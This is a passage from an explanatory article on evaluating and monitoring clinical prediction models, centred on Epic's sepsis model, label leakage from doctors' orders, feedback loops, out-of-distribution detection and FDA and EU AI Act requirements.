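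Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's low threshold suited a team that wanted to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more cases, and it cannot raise the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. EHRIntelligence quotes another evaluation in which higher thresholds led to too many missed cases and later detection.

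### How a doctor's suspicion becomes an input

A patient's record can reflect what doctors already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The doctor may also start antibiotics or intravenous fluids before the results arrive. These orders enter the record, where the model can use them in its next score. If the patient later meets the formal definition of sepsis, a high score counts as a successful prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first.

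Researchers call this label leakage. The order shows that a diagnosis is already under way, just as a chest drain shows that someone has already treated a collapsed lung. It predicts sepsis well in past records, but it is missing for patients whose sepsis nobody yet suspects, who are the ones an early warning should find.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score before three different cut-off times:

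| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Patients with an alert were about as likely to have sepsis as patients in general. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the definition, so the second row also includes many scores calculated after a doctor had begun to act.

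The AUC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted only those from before the order for fluids. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make the order an especially informative cue.

Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information and fewer scores to take the highest from. To separate the effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the earlier cut-off lowered both models' AUCs equally, it would account for about 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, leaving about 0.06 for leakage. This split is rough because both models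 ended up near chance. Whatever the cause, the Epic model did not identify patients before their doctors did.

### Evidence that the alerts helped

In response, Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had linked the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and to antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients whose doctors saw the alerts received antibiotics faster than patients under usual care, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study elsewhere that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

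The benefits at MetroHealth are compatible with the results at Michigan, because an alert can speed up treatment even if a doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by prompting a busy team to act or bringing in a pharmacist. A trial that compares patients with and without alerts measures the effect of the whole alert system. It is the right test of whether a hospital should use the system, but it does not show that the model detects sepsis that doctors have missed.

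### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard based on suspected infection and organ damage. The new model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

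Three evaluations from 2026 used the Sepsis-3 definition:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems after the new model had gone into use. The team included researchers from the critical 2021 study and the leader of MetroHealth's trial.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently at Mass General Brigham, so doctors never saw its scores.
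- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also ran it silently, at Tufts Medicine, but without local retraining.

| Health system | Patient visits | AUC before sepsis | AUC before doctors acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 54,420 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
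| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.75 (before a lactate order) |
| Tufts | 31,951 | 0.86 | – |

The second version is better. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the original had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The last two columns differ little at those sites, which suggests that the second version depends much less on doctors' orders.

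The result from Mass General Brigham is harder to interpret. Counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may still be using the lactate order as a cue. But a measure of precision rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients being compared. The lower AUC is therefore a reason to investigate lactate orders further, but it does not prove leakage.

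These evaluations also leave out some patients. The new model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before a count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

A warning before the formal onset of sepsis may still come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

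### One score per patient or every score

Most of these studies use only the highest score from each patient's stay. Tuttle and colleagues compared this approach with one that checks, for each hour's score, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. Switching to the hourly method lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts per true alert from about six to 24.

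They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. It uses hindsight to choose a septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, and leaves out any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays, which give the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The hourly method is closer to what a doctor experiences, though its result depends on the chosen time window.

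Hospitals often silence further alerts for a few hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later, correct alert, so a hospital needs to evaluate the alerts its staff will actually receive as well as the model's scores.

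### What a hospital can monitor

After release, a hospital can track three kinds of data:

- Inputs, such as patients' ages, the share who have a lactate test and the number of missing values. These are available immediately.
- Outputs, such as the average score and the number of alerts, which are also available immediately.
- Outcomes, such as which patients developed sepsis. These take longer to collect, but they allow the hospital to calculate the AUC and the share of alerts that were correct.

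Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, its outputs, or the relationship between its inputs and the label. Monitoring inputs and outputs can reveal some problems early, for example if a laboratory changes its units and every score rises overnight. But inputs and outputs can stay the same while a cue the model relies on stops predicting the label.

Suppose a model raises an alert whenever a doctor orders a lactate test. At first, doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis. Then the hospital introduces a schedule under which every fifth patient has the test, whatever the doctor thinks. In this invented example, the results for 1,000 patients are:

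| | Tests ordered on suspicion | Tests ordered by schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested (input) | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with an alert (output) | 200 | 200 |
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 70 |
| Patients with both sepsis and an alert | 60 | 14 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 30% | 7% |
| Share of sepsis cases found | 86% | 20% |

The first three rows do not change, so a hospital that tracked them separately would see nothing wrong. Each input has the same distribution as before, but P(y | x), the chance of sepsis given the inputs, has changed. Comparing each patient's alert with that patient's outcome reveals the fault. A check on combinations of inputs might also show that tested patients no longer had more fevers than others, but only if someone had thought to track that combination.

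Tracking outcomes reveals a change only if the hospital measures the right thing. Dutta and colleagues calculated the new model's AUC weekly for more than five months and found no drift. The original model might have passed a similar check at Michigan. If the hospital had counted all scores up to discharge, it could have seen an AUC of about 0.87 every week, because doctors kept ordering the same tests for the same reasons. The leakage was there from the beginning, so there was no change to detect. To find it, the hospital would have had to exclude the scores that came after doctors acted, as Kamran and colleagues did.

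### When an alert changes the outcome

Outcomes become harder to interpret once doctors respond to the alerts. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this with a published hospital model. They changed some patients' records as if an alert had led to extra treatment that worked. The more often they did this, the lower the measured AUC became, although the model had not changed. A hospital that saw such a drop might replace a model that was saving lives.

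They propose a correction. Let A be an alert, D the bad outcome and C the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model has caused. If the model affects patients only through its alerts, then

true share of correct alerts = P(D | A) − C / P(A)

Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alerts lead doctors to give treatment that prevents deterioration in ten of the 40, so the record shows 30 correct alerts out of 100. Ten fewer bad outcomes among 1,000 patients means C is −0.01, and the corrected share is 0.30 + 0.01 / 0.10, or 40%.

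In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But a real hospital does not know C, so it has to estimate how well the treatment works and how much the alerts have changed its use. It also has to assume that no unmeasured difference between treated and untreated patients distorts the result, which it cannot fully test. The method allows only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

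Sepsis alerts can also appear more accurate than they are. The Sepsis-3 definition counts an infection as suspected only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that the overall rate of sepsis diagnoses did not change significantly after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the old model, so the comparison does not show what the rate would have been without alerts.

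Hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients would avoid both errors, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this raises ethical concerns once doctors rely on the model. A silent trial before release, like the one at Mass General Brigham, avoids this problem but cannot show how the model performs after doctors start responding to its alerts.

Retraining can turn these altered outcomes into a new spurious correlation. If high-risk patients do well because of the alerts, a model trained on their records may learn that they were at low risk, just as the pneumonia models learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that few prognostic models account for this, and that current reporting guidelines do not require developers to report how treatment might affect a model's later performance.

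### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some systems check each input as it arrives and decline to give an answer if the input is too unlike the training data. A common method calculates a familiarity score from the model's own outputs. If fₖ(x) is the model's raw score for class k, then

familiarity = ln Σ exp(fₖ(x))

The system accepts the input if this number is above a threshold, which developers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

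A spurious cue can defeat this check. A bird classifier that relies on the background might give a duck on water raw scores of 6 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", for a familiarity of about 6. It might give a boat on water scores of 5 and 0, for a familiarity of about 5. With a threshold of 4, the system would accept the boat and classify it as a waterbird.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with versions of the Waterbirds dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training images. They then showed the networks two kinds of unfamiliar image: landscapes without birds, which contained the cue, and unrelated pictures such as house numbers and indoor scenes, which did not. The detector wrongly accepted these shares:

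| Background matches the bird in training | Unrelated pictures accepted | Landscapes without birds accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 60% |
| 70% | 37% | 74% |
| 90% | 51% | 74% |

The detector was much worse at rejecting images that contained the cue. But even at 50%, where the background does not predict the bird, it accepted 60% of the landscapes, probably because they look like the training images. The further rise to 74% is uncertain because results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs. The networks classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the land scenes as landbirds, which is better evidence that the cue mattered.

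Ming and colleagues also compared five detectors at the 70% level. Two of them examined the network's internal features instead of its outputs and accepted fewer than 1% of the unrelated pictures, but still accepted 69% and 58% of the landscapes. In another test, where gender was a cue for grey hair, all five accepted more than 70% of the photographs of bald men.

These percentages describe detectors available in 2021, and newer ones may do better. But Ming and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that a classifier that relies on a cue will be arbitrarily confident about some unfamiliar inputs containing that cue. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this for a detector that depends on the classifier's confidence.

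A detector of this kind would have been little help with the original sepsis model. The fault lay in what the model inferred from a blood-culture order, and records with and without such an order are both familiar.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. In December 2024 it finalised guidance that lets manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their applications to sell AI devices. The plan describes the intended changes, such as retraining on new data, explains how the manufacturer will test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* notes that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have agreed five guiding principles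 for such plans.

Manufacturers don't have to submit a plan of this kind, and formal monitoring plans seem to be rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues that found only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models for health care had plans for surveillance after release. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

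The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles are especially relevant:

- Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must also be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting in which people will use the system.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. If a system continues to learn after release, developers must also address feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs.
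- Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, according to a written plan.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The original Act placed medical devices in the second category.

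Neither the FDA's guidance on planned changes nor these three articles specifically require a test for spurious correlations. A data audit such as G-AUDIT could help a developer meet Article 10, and a test at another hospital could help show robustness under Article 15, but the Act requires neither. Article 72 also does not specify which of a model's predictions to count. A developer could therefore monitor a sepsis score diligently, count every prediction up to discharge, and report a high, steady AUC for a model whose predictions only reflect what doctors already suspect.
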